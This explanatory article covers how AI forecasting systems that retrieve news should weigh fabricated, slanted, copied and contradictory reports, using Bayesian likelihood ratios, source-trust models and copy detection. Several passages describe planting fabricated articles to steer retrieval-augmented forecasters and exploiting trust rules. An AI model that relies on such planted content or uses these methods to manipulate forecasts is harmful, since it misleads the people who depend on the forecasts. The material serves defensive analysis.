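# How AI forecasting systems should weigh misleading or contradictory news sources

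## How AI forecasters use news, and how news misleads them

AI forecasting systems estimate how likely a future event is, such as an election result, a central bank's decision or a bankruptcy. They work mainly from text, and nearly all are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model has no information about events after its training ended, so its builders attach a search tool. A system that searches for documents, gives them to a language model and returns a forecast is called a retrieval-augmented forecaster. It relies mostly on the news it finds, and some of that news is wrong.

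Suppose an AI forecaster is asked in October whether a regional airline will file for insolvency by 31 December, and its search returns two articles. A trade newsletter, citing "people close to the lenders", reports that the banks have refused to extend the airline's main loan and that a filing is weeks away. A national newspaper, after interviewing the finance chief, reports that the same banks have all but agreed to the extension. The newsletter's source may be someone inside a bank, or someone who has bet against the airline's shares. The finance chief knows more about the loan than any reporter does, but also has good reason to sound calm. If the forecaster follows whichever article it happens to give more weight, anyone who can publish an article can steer it. If it discards both, it may lose the most important fact available.

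### What a forecast is and how to score it

The system outputs a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.20 for the airline means a one-in-five chance of insolvency. Across fifty questions with forecasts of 0.20, about ten of the events should happen.

A sensible starting point for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often similar events happen. If 6 of 150 comparable airlines fail in a typical year, the base rate is 4%. News about a particular airline then moves its forecast up or down.

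Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a 70% chance is well calibrated at that level if about 70 of them occur. If only 55 occur, those forecasts were too high by 15 percentage points.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.20 scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if the airline survives and (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if it fails. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose the newsletter's story is false and raises the forecast from 0.20 to 0.60. If the airline survives, the forecast scores 0.36 instead of 0.04.

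Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when f = p.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. It sorts forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, finds the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to 60 events, of which 9 happened (15%), and 80% to 40 events, of which 26 happened (65%). The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

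A forecaster with a low expected calibration error (ECE) may still be useless. If 4% of airlines failed, a forecaster that never read the news and answered 4% for every airline could have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be about 0.038, and a forecaster that could identify the failing airlines in advance would easily do better. Testing robustness to misleading news therefore requires both measures, as well as questions on which the news was accurate.

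### The standard pipeline

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system whose outline many later ones share, though its models are long out of date. Using the airline as an example, the system worked as follows.

1. A language model wrote the search queries. One prompt produced queries about the question itself ("airline insolvency"). Another first broke the question into parts, which for the airline might be loan due dates, fuel prices and winter bookings.
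2. The queries went to two news search services, Google News and NewsCatcher. Halawi and colleagues tested the system on past questions, so it could use only articles from before the date of the simulated forecast.
3. A cheaper model read the title and first 250 words of each article, rated its relevance to the question, and dropped the low scorers.
4. The cheaper model then condensed each remaining article to the details that bore on the question. The 15 most relevant summaries went forward.
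5. The forecasting model restated the question, listed arguments for each outcome, weighed them by importance and gave a first probability. It then checked that number for over- or underconfidence and against historical base rates.
6. The system collected six forecasts, three from GPT-4 under different prompts and three from a version that Halawi and colleagues had trained further on reasoning that had beaten the human crowd. It combined them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the pull of the extremes.

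The system had a Brier score of 0.179 on 914 test questions, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on the platforms that posed the questions.

### Systems in which the model runs its own search

In the 2024 pipeline, the researchers fixed the search procedure in advance. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that lets the model direct its own search. Ten agents, copies of the model that each decide their own next step, work on the question separately. An agent that has read the newsletter's story can search for the lender's name, then for court filings, then for the loan's terms, and stop when it has enough information. It then gives a probability and writes out its reasoning.

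Single runs were unstable because an agent could miss key information, rely too heavily on a wrong base rate, or produce an outlier by chance. On 498 questions, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and taking the median instead gave almost the same score (0.1138).

Alur and colleagues also tried giving all ten forecasts to another model and asking it for a better one. That scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. So in their final design, the supervisor instead identifies where the ten lines of reasoning disagree and runs further searches to settle those points, such as for a base rate or to check a factual claim. It then writes a revised forecast and rates its confidence in the revision as high, medium or low. Only a high-confidence revision replaces the average. This version scored 0.1125.

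The last step is a statistical correction. Language models tend to hedge towards 0.5, giving perhaps 0.6 to an event whose real probability is 0.85, and the AIA Forecaster corrects for this with Platt scaling, which here means multiplying the log odds by a constant:

log(q / (1 − q)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the combined forecast and q is the published one. A forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.67, and one of 0.8 becomes 0.92. Alur and colleagues found that this adjustment helps on average, but they point out that it moves a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 further in the wrong direction. It can therefore amplify the effect of false news. If a false article moves the combined forecast from 0.3 to 0.7, the published forecast moves from 0.19 to 0.81.

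xAI used a much simpler method with its Grok model. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that xAI gave the model the question and its standard tools (search of the social network X, web search and a Python interpreter), generated eight forecasts and averaged them. The paper also describes a system from a company called Cassi, which is closer to the 2024 pipeline. It generates sub-questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then reason about the question, and another model combines their reasoning. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, Cassi's system also compares its forecast with the market price. If the two differ widely, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it.

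### How accurate these systems are in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with a sustained record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. A July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, and that Cassi's ranked above the superforecaster median on prediction-market questions. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them to make the comparison. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is fixed. Live contests avoid this problem and also suggest that the best systems are close to the best people. Wilson (2026),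 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

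### Where source reliability could enter

These scores are averages over whatever news the systems found, so they are weak evidence of how a system performs on a question where somebody has planted a story. That depends on whether any step accounts for source reliability (how closely a source's reports depend on the truth) or provenance (who published a report, who wrote it and which original account it relies on).

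Builders commonly guard against misleading news only by choosing what their systems search. The AIA Forecaster draws on a collection of news that Alur and colleagues call high-quality. But the outlets are chosen before anyone asks a question, and that choice cannot help when a good newspaper accurately quotes a finance chief who is wrong. The Grok system's tools, by contrast, can access the open web and X, where almost anyone can post.

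Rating articles for relevance mostly doesn't check their quality. Halawi and colleagues added a relevance rating to keep irrelevant articles from misleading the model, and Cassi's filter also considers recency. A false report from yesterday that the airline's banks have pulled out would pass both filters, because it is both relevant and recent. An obvious addition would be to have the same cheap model rate the source as well, but the published descriptions of these pipelines include no such step.

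Summarising an article can also mislead the forecasting model. A summariser can easily shorten "People close to the lenders say the banks have refused" to "the banks have refused", and the model then can't discount the claim for coming from an anonymous source. A summariser instructed to keep the publisher, the attribution and the hedging words would use a few more words per article.

At the reasoning step, the 2024 prompt told the model to weigh arguments by importance, which is different from reliability. The newsletter's story, for example, is very important but of doubtful reliability. A model may still consider the source without being told to.

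Averaging forecasts gives limited protection against false news because it reduces independent noise but not shared error. Suppose each of n forecasts contains a shared error with variance s² and independent noise with variance v. The variance of the average is s² + v/n. Averaging ten runs cuts the noise variance to a tenth and leaves the shared error unchanged. If the same false article moves all ten agents' forecasts by 15 points, the average also moves by 15 points. Separate searches help only if some agents miss the article, and thorough searching makes that less likely. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt the AIA and Grok systems from their published descriptions and found that a planted article reached at least one agent or run about nine times in ten.

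The AIA supervisor comes closest to a real check, since it can look up a disputed claim. But it starts from disagreements among the ten agents, and there are none about a story they have all accepted. Its threshold for acting is also high. In the version that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt, the supervisor's reasoning mentioned thin sourcing in 29% of the runs with a planted article, yet its forecast replaced the average in only 10 of 300. The failed attempt at free revision showed why the threshold is needed, but the threshold also keeps moderate doubt about a source, usually the most anyone can have, from changing the forecast.

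### Six kinds of bad evidence

"Misleading news" covers several different problems, and a check that catches one may be useless against another.

| Kind | What it could look like for the airline | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | A report that a lender has called in its loan, when nothing of the sort happened | No trace of the event in filings, at the lender or in independent coverage |
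| Distorted in one fact | A genuine article on the quarterly results in which cash of $40 million has become $4 million | Comparison with the original document |
| Slanted | Accurate articles that quote angry creditors at length and leave out the new investor | Coverage with a different slant, or the full set of facts |
| Speculative or outdated | A column on what "could" happen by Christmas, or last year's story about a loan the airline has since repaid | The hedging words and the date |
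| Copied | Nine websites repeating the newsletter's story | The common original behind all nine |
| Contradictory | The newsletter against the newspaper | Each source's record and access, or a third account |

Slanted coverage can pass a sentence-by-sentence fact check because every sentence may be true. A distorted article has a real publisher, a real author and mostly real facts, so checking its provenance may not help unless somebody finds the original figure. Unlike the other five, contradiction involves a pair of articles, one of which may be sound. It is also useful, because without the newspaper's interview the forecaster would have no sign that the newsletter's story was in dispute.

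Alur and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to establish when a web page first appeared, partly because publishers update pages later. When they tested their system on past events and told the search service to return nothing published after a cutoff date, an estimated 1.65% of results still contained later information. In live use, unreliable dates could lead a system to mistake an old story for a new one.

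A case from August 2026 shows how copying can spread fabricated polls. According to ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), an Associated Press story, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies posted at least three invented polls, on Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Nevada's governor's race and the Los Angeles mayoral race. The Los Angeles poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of Councilmember Nithya Raman. Bass's campaign shared it as evidence of momentum, the California Post covered it, and social media accounts that collect polls passed on the firm's numbers. The firm later admitted to the Los Angeles Times that the results were fake, and described itself on its website as a "short-term social experiment" in how unverified polling spreads. The campaign deleted its post and said in its defence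 that multiple news outlets had reported the poll.

That defence contains the same mistake a forecaster makes when it counts copies of a claim as confirmation. All of those reports came from the same invented table. The AP's account concerns campaigns and news outlets, not AI systems, but a forecaster that searches the web and social media could have found the same posts, which would have been recent and relevant.

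The New York Times, Real Clear Politics and the polling aggregator FiftyPlusOne all left the polls out of their databases. Staff at the Times and FiftyPlusOne noticed that the firm had not disclosed basic details, including who ran it, asked for more information, and got no reply. This check on provenance worked without anyone having to prove the numbers false or judge whether a 12-point lead was plausible. But Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, acknowledged that the firm could have invented plausible answers to her questions too. Recognizing a pollster's name is not enough either. In 2010 the blog Daily Kos said that the polling its contractor, Research 2000, had done for it was fraudulent.

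Distrusting every single-source report from an interested party would also cause errors. On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI would release Grok 4 just after 4 July. Alur and colleagues use this example to show how news affects a prediction market. The odds of a release before the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%, and the market resolved to yes on 22 July. Musk was the only source and had a product to promote, but the bettors who acted on his announcement at once were right. However, he controlled the release, whereas the airline's finance chief has no control over the banks.

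## How far one report should move a forecast

The newsletter's story about the airline deserves weight to the extent that such stories appear more often before real insolvencies than at other times. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Write E for the event (the airline files by 31 December) and R for the report. After reading R, the probability of E is P(R|E) × P(E) / P(R), where P(R|E) is the probability that the report appears if the airline is going to file. The probability of no filing is P(R|not E) × P(not E) / P(R). Dividing the first expression by the second removes P(R), which would be hard to estimate, and leaves:

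P(E|R) / P(not E|R) = P(E) / P(not E) × P(R|E) / P(R|not E)

The odds of an event after a report (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not, so a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

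Suppose the newsletter warned of 90% of the airline insolvencies in its field before they happened, and printed the same kind of warning about 2% of the airlines that survived. Its hit rate is h = 0.9 and its false-alarm rate is a = 0.02, so the likelihood ratio is h/a = 45. If 5% of comparable airlines fail, the posterior odds of failure after a warning are 45/19, or about 2.4, and the forecast rises from 5% to 70%.

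### The ceiling on a single report

That is a big jump for one anonymous story, and it assumes that the newsletter's ordinary reporting produced it. Some reports appear for reasons that have nothing to do with the facts. A short seller (someone who has bet on the shares falling) may have planted the story, or a columnist may predict a wave of failures every autumn. Let f be the probability that the report would appear regardless of the truth. With probability 1 − f the usual rates apply, so:

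P(R|E) = (1 − f)h + f

P(R|not E) = (1 − f)a + f

likelihood ratio = ((1 − f)h + f) / ((1 − f)a + f)

The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least f, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/f, however good the source is in other respects. With f = 0.1, the newsletter's ratio drops from 45 to 0.91/0.118, or 7.7, and the forecast rises to only 29%.

| f | Ceiling (1/f) | Likelihood ratio | Forecast from a 1% base rate | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
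|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 45 | 31% | 70% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 30 | 23% | 61% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 13 | 12% | 41% | 77% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.7 | 7% | 29% | 66% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3% | 13% | 43% | 75% |

Because of this ceiling, a single report can make an unlikely event more likely than not only if f is smaller than the prior odds. For an event with a 5% base rate, f must be below about 0.053, and for a 1% event, below about 0.01.

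The same structure appears in work on DNA evidence. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, distinguished two reasons a laboratory might report a match with the wrong person. Two people may share a profile by coincidence, or the laboratory may have swapped the samples or misread the test. Their likelihood ratio is the one above with h = 1, the chance of coincidence in place of a, and the chance of laboratory error in place of f. In one of their cases, the police find a suspect by searching a databank, so the prior odds are only 1 to 1,000, and the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion. The posterior odds would be a million to one if laboratories never erred, but an error probability of 1 in 10,000 cuts them to ten to one.

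A rise in f lowers the likelihood ratio most for careful sources. Going from f = 0 to f = 0.1 cuts the newsletter's ratio from 45 to 7.7, while that of a sloppier outlet with the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 falls from 4.5 to 3.3. A forecaster that can't rule out a forgery under a newspaper's name therefore gains little from the newspaper's reputation for checking its facts.

Even if the newsletter is honest, its story about a refused loan is only indirect evidence of a filing. Suppose lenders refuse an extension to 80% of the airlines that go on to file and 10% of those that do not. The refusal itself then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and no report of it can have a higher one. If the newsletter reports 90% of real refusals and invents one in 2% of other cases, its story has a ratio of 6.7 even with f = 0, and the forecast rises from 5% to 26%. A model that moves straight from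 "the banks have refused" to a high probability of insolvency has skipped the step of estimating how strongly a refusal predicts a filing.

### Who profits, and who has stayed silent

The right value of f depends on the claim as well as the outlet. Thompson and colleagues point out that, in the DNA case, the only errors that matter are those that would produce a false match with this particular suspect. Likewise, if a newspaper reports that the airline carried 1,284,311 passengers in September, readers rightly believe it, although the prior probability of that exact figure was tiny. A misprint could have produced any of a million other numbers, and nobody had a reason to invent this one. An insolvency story is different because a short seller inventing a story would choose that one.

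This is why f should be higher where somebody profits from moving the forecast. Suppose the newsletter ordinarily prints a baseless story of this kind 1% of the time, but so many short sellers are betting against the airline that the forecaster sees a 10% chance that one of them planted this story. Then f is about 0.11, and the story lifts the forecast to 27% instead of 61%. f should also be higher if people are betting heavily on the question in a prediction market. The same applies if traders are known to act on the forecaster's own output, because a planted story can then be profitable even if no human believes it.

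Interested parties can also have a high f without lying. The finance chief would probably sound calm about the loan whether or not the banks were about to agree, so the reassurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A signed loan agreement would be much stronger evidence, because the airline could not easily produce one without the banks.

The breadth of the search also matters. If each of 1,000 websites independently has a 0.1% chance of carrying a baseless story about the airline, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Finding a report somewhere online that the airline will fail is therefore very weak evidence, even if each website is unlikely to publish a baseless one.

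What makes the single report look weak in that case is the silence of the other 999 sites, and silence has a likelihood ratio of its own. An outlet stays silent with probability (1 − f)(1 − h) if the event is coming and (1 − f)(1 − a) if it is not. The factor 1 − f cancels and leaves (1 − h)/(1 − a). Suppose a financial news agency would by now have reported a coming insolvency 60% of the time, with the same 2% false-alarm rate, and it has published nothing. Its silence has a ratio of 0.4/0.98, or 0.41, which would bring the forecast down from 29% to 14%. (This treats the two outlets as independent. Reports that copy or contradict each other need a fuller treatment.)

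Silence is weaker evidence an hour after a story breaks than a week later, and it is also weaker when the talks are secret or the search tool is poor. If the tool finds only 70% of the agency's relevant articles, the forecast should fall to 19% rather than 14%. A forecaster that only reads what its search returns will miss this evidence, because search results do not list the outlets that did not report the story.

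Some formal models don't treat a source's silence as evidence. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, assume that whether a source speaks at all is independent of the truth. This assumption suits a witness answering a question but fits news poorly, because outlets seldom report that an airline is still solvent.

### Judging the claim and the source together

Forecasters usually don't know how reliable a source is, but they can judge it partly by what it claims. If an outlet reports that an apparently healthy airline has collapsed, the report is evidence of the collapse and also some reason to doubt the outlet. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) compare two models from philosophy that describe this double effect in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*.

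In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it makes the claim with some fixed probability r whatever the facts are. If p is the prior probability of the event and t the prior probability that the source is reliable, then after the report:

likelihood ratio = (t + (1 − t)r) / ((1 − t)r)

probability that the source is reliable = tp / (tp + (1 − t)r)

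If p = 0.05, t = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the report raises the probability of insolvency from 5% to 32% and lowers the probability that the newsletter is reliable from 80% to 29%. Trust falls whenever p is smaller than r. If r were 0.02, because even an unreliable newsletter would rarely print such a claim, the same unlikely claim would raise trust to 91%. If an unreliable source always made the claim (r = 1), the likelihood ratio would be 1/(1 − t), which is the 1/f ceiling with f = 1 − t.

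The 32% already accounts for the claim being improbable. A forecaster can easily count the base rate twice by lowering its trust in the newsletter to 29% for making an unlikely claim, then using that 29% to weigh the same claim. It would then arrive at 9%.

Erik Olsson's model, developed with Staffan Angere, allows for sources that are worse than useless. Reliability is a number x between 0 and 1, the probability that the source gives the right answer, and the reader holds a spread of beliefs about x. A source with x = 0.5 might as well toss a coin. Below 0.5 it is anti-reliable, and its claims are evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one vehicle over another. If T is the reader's average estimate of x, the updates after a positive report are:

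new p = Tp / (Tp + (1 − T)(1 − p))

new weight on x = old weight on x × (xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)) / (Tp + (1 − T)(1 − p))

Values of x that fit the reader's current opinion gain weight. This can go wrong over several reports, though it seems sensible for one. Suppose the newsletter publishes three warnings about the airline, each based on new information, and the reader starts with p = 0.05 and T = 0.67 (with weight on x rising in a straight line from zero). The first warning raises the forecast to 9.5% and lowers T to 0.52. The second raises the forecast to 10.4% and lowers T to 0.43. The reader now treats the newsletter as anti-reliable, so the third warning lowers the forecast to 8.1%.

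A reader who had kept trust fixed at 0.67 would have reached 30%. An exact calculation gives 17%, because it accounts for the newsletter having been right all three times if the airline does fail. Olsson's updates lose that link because they treat belief in the claim and trust in the source as separate after each step. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, suggest for related reasons that people who update this way are only "naive" Bayesians.

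People tend to move toward claims from reliable sources and away from claims from unreliable ones. Collins and colleagues had 99 volunteers rate claims from 0 to 10, for instance that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, before and after learning who had made them. Ratings rose by 1.8 points on average when the source was reliable, such as a clinical nurse specialist, and fell by 0.7 when it was unreliable, such as a drug addict. The fall fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a useless source has no effect. A repeat with 79 other people gave the same pattern. In a companion experiment, unexpected claims lowered the rated reliability of their sources by 1.1 points, but a repeat was inconclusive. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, however, found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model in their own test of how people revise trust. These results all come from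 short invented scenarios, and they don't show whether people are right to respond this way.

### When plausibility is a good guide to a source

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to test whether revising trust in this way makes beliefs more accurate. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, they compared simulated readers who revised their trust by Olsson's rule with readers who assumed that every source was right 66% of the time, giving each reader ten pieces of evidence. When the readers started with no opinion (p = 0.5), revising trust made them almost no more accurate, and when the source was better than chance, they did slightly worse than readers who never revised. When they started from the true base rate, the revisers did somewhat better, and their estimates of the source also improved. Errors stayed high over much of the range with either method.

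Judging a source by how plausible its reports seem helps when the reader's prior opinion rests on solid knowledge from elsewhere. If audited accounts show that the airline has two years of cash, the newsletter's story that it cannot pay next week's wages is a reason to doubt the newsletter. If the prior opinion is a guess, or rests on earlier articles from the same few sources, the method mostly gives more credit to whichever source agreed first.

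Revising trust in a source can also lock in an error. Vallinder and Olsson describe a "spiral of distrust" in which an unlucky run of wrong results persuades an inquirer that a decent source is unreliable, and the correct results that follow then look like further proof of that. The order of the evidence also matters. Von Sydow and colleagues show that a reader with fixed trust who receives one report for a claim and one against it returns to the starting point, while a reader who revises trust does not. An AI forecaster that revised trust this way could give different answers depending on how its search tool sorted the results.

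In the same paper, 50 simulated agents investigated a true claim using evidence that was right 66% of the time. Agents who talked to each other and revised their trust were closest to the truth after about 20 steps. By step 50, agents who talked but kept their trust fixed had overtaken them, because some of the trust-revising groups had split into camps that treated each other's messages as evidence for the opposite. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, found that even agents who never communicated could end up at opposite extremes if they revised their trust, but none did if they kept it fixed. These agents have no motives and only one yes-or-no question to settle, so the effect sizes probably do not carry over to news. The mechanism should carry over, since it only requires a reader who judges sources by whether they agree with what the reader already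 believes.

Anti-reliability seems the riskiest part of Olsson's model for an AI forecaster to adopt. If a system treats a claim on a discredited website as evidence that the claim is false, anyone who wants to lower its forecast can publish a true warning there. The formula with f avoids this problem because its likelihood ratio never falls below 1 as long as h is at least as large as a. It may make sense to read a few sources in reverse, such as a company that denies being in trouble only when it is, but a forecaster would want a record of past cases first.

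### Can anyone measure h, a and f?

A source's false-positive rate is rarely known. Even for DNA laboratories, commentators' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A study for the US National Institute of Justice estimated that two blind tests a year at each of 150 laboratories would cost between $450,000 and about $3 million, and the study's directors recommended postponing the programme. News outlets are harder to test than laboratories because counting hits and false alarms requires recurring events with observable outcomes, as Hahn and colleagues (2024) note, and many news claims concern one-off events.

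They also point out that misjudging the quality of evidence does little lasting harm where independent evidence is plentiful, provided the reader is right about which way it points. But a forecaster with one report and a deadline can't rely on later evidence to correct the error. Nor can the forecaster avoid judging that quality by declining to choose numbers, because every change in a forecast implies a likelihood ratio. A system that goes from 5% to 60% after reading the newsletter has used a ratio of 28.5. By the 1/f ceiling, it has assumed that f is at most 3.5%, and its builders can consider whether that is plausible for an anonymously sourced story.

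Rough values of h and a are often enough. With f = 0.1, the final forecast stays between 17% and 33% as h ranges from 0.5 to 1 and a from 0.01 to 0.05. With f = 0, the same ranges give forecasts from 34% to 84%. The value of f matters more. When it is uncertain, the correct likelihood ratio for a single report uses the average of its plausible values, which gives a more cautious forecast than averaging the forecasts themselves. If f is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2, the forecasts for the two values are 55% and 18%. The correct forecast is 27%, while their midpoint is about 37%.

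If a source has a track record, a forecasting system can estimate the likelihood ratio directly, without separating h, a and f. Suppose the newsletter has reported 50 imminent insolvencies and 20 of those companies filed, in a field where 5% normally do. The odds among its reports are 20 to 30 and the base odds are 1 to 19, so the likelihood ratio is 12.7. With only 50 cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 7 to 22.

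The calculation also shows why a source's share of correct stories is a poor measure of its value. The newsletter was wrong 60% of the time and still deserves weight, while an outlet whose predictions come true 95% of the time has shown no skill if it only predicts things that happen 95% of the time anyway. Thompson and colleagues call the reverse mistake the false positive fallacy, which is to treat a laboratory's reported match as 99% certain because the laboratory wrongly declares a match in only 1% of the cases where there is none. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability that the match is real is below 10%.

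The newsletter's record describes only its past behaviour. Someone who wants to move a forecast could buy a small publication with a good history, or feed one false story to an honest editor. For a claim that somebody would pay to plant, the forecaster has to estimate f by judging motive and opportunity, even when the source's past ratio is known.

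## Copied, corroborating and contradictory reports

Suppose four more articles now warn that the airline will file for insolvency. Each would have a likelihood ratio of 7.7 on its own, like the newsletter's story with f = 0.1. If the five reports are independent, their ratios multiply:

posterior odds = 1/19 × 7.7 × 7.7 × 7.7 × 7.7 × 7.7 ≈ 1,400

That puts the forecast above 99.9%. Independence here means that someone who already knew whether the airline would file could not use one outlet's report to predict whether another would run the story.

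Now suppose all five articles reprint the same news agency report. Once the agency has published it, the reprints are equally likely whether the story is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The forecast is 29%, the same as for a single report.

A forecaster often can't tell which case it faces. The table shows the correct forecast when all five articles might share one origin, and are independent if they don't.

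| Chance of a shared origin | 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 99.9% | 96% | 74% | 41% | 29% |

A small chance of copying matters so much because five independent false alarms are extremely unlikely. Each has a probability of 0.118, so the probability of all five is about 2 in 100,000. With even a 1% chance of copying, one repeated mistake is about 50 times as likely as five separate ones.

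Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that the text of the reports may not be enough to determine the correct forecast. The proof considers two reports that agree, each from a source that is right 70% of the time, on a question with a prior probability of 50%. The correct forecast is 70% if one report is a copy of the other and 84.5% if they are independent. A forecaster that sees only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 7 points in one of them.

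Separate reporting doesn't guarantee independence either. If one short seller may have briefed all five outlets, the 1/f ceiling applies to the whole group. With f = 0.1, the combined ratio cannot exceed 10 and the forecast cannot exceed about 34%, however many outlets carry the story.

A copy can add a little evidence if the copier checks the story first. Suppose each of the four other outlets would reprint a true wire story 90% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, because an editor sometimes calls the lender. If the editors check independently, rather than all calling the same press officer, four reprints raise the forecast from 29% to 39%.

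People often count one source twice, and web publishing makes this easy. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines as one example of false information on the web.

### How many independent sources a group is worth

Between full independence and exact copying, sources share part of their error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated what such a group is worth. Suppose n analysts estimate how much cash the airline has. Their errors average zero and follow a joint normal distribution, all with the same variance V, and the errors of any two analysts correlate at r. The average of their estimates has variance V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent estimates would have variance V/m. Setting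 the two equal gives:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never reaches it. With r = 0.6, that limit is 1.67. Five analysts are worth 5/3.4, or 1.47, independent ones, and fifty are worth 1.64.

Correlations this high are common. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites an average of 0.60 among 13 staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its number of advertising pages, and figures from 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sports forecasting. Some of these may be correlations between forecasts rather than between errors. Such figures can overstate r, because good forecasts agree partly because they are right.

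Assuming that every pair correlates equally is less restrictive than it sounds, because the error of a plain average depends only on the average variance and average covariance. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) uses this to explain why the gains from averaging forecasts from more members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters shrink rapidly.

Language models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula, they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models making rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 models equivalent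 to 1.65 independent ones. Asking several models whether a source looks reliable is therefore a weak check.

Bara tested the same effect when one model reads a document repeatedly, as an AI forecaster's parallel agents may do. A small model read invented memos and estimated a fictional company's revenue. Bara then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one reading, but 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. The readings shared so much error that averaging 32 of them cut the variance by only 18%. When 16 readings came from 16 separate memos, treating them as independent did no harm.

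The formula suits numerical estimates better than yes-or-no reports. In the table above, a 10% chance of a shared origin means that any two reports have a correlation of exactly 0.1. Under the formula, the five articles would be worth 3.6 independent ones and the forecast would be 99%, but the correct forecast is 74%. The error arises because a normal distribution spreads the dependence evenly over all cases, while copying reproduces one mistake in full. For news, it is usually more useful to estimate the chance that everything came from one account than to estimate the correlation.

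### Recognising a copy

Searching for similar wording can be a very unreliable way to find copied articles. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their stated reasoning. Rewording the reasoning changed the average number of groups by 1.4, but quadrupling the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04. The test used deliberately artificial wording, so it doesn't show how often such programs fail. A newsroom that rewrites a wire story would also mislead such a program, but on a smaller scale.

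Shared mistakes are better evidence. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, start from the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree on the right answer, but they will seldom make the same mistake independently. Let ε be the probability that a source is wrong, k the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of its items that a copier copies. Each item that two sources both report then multiplies the odds that one copied the other by:

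- c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c if they give the same true answer
- ck/ε + 1 − c if they give the same false answer
- 1 − c if they give different answers

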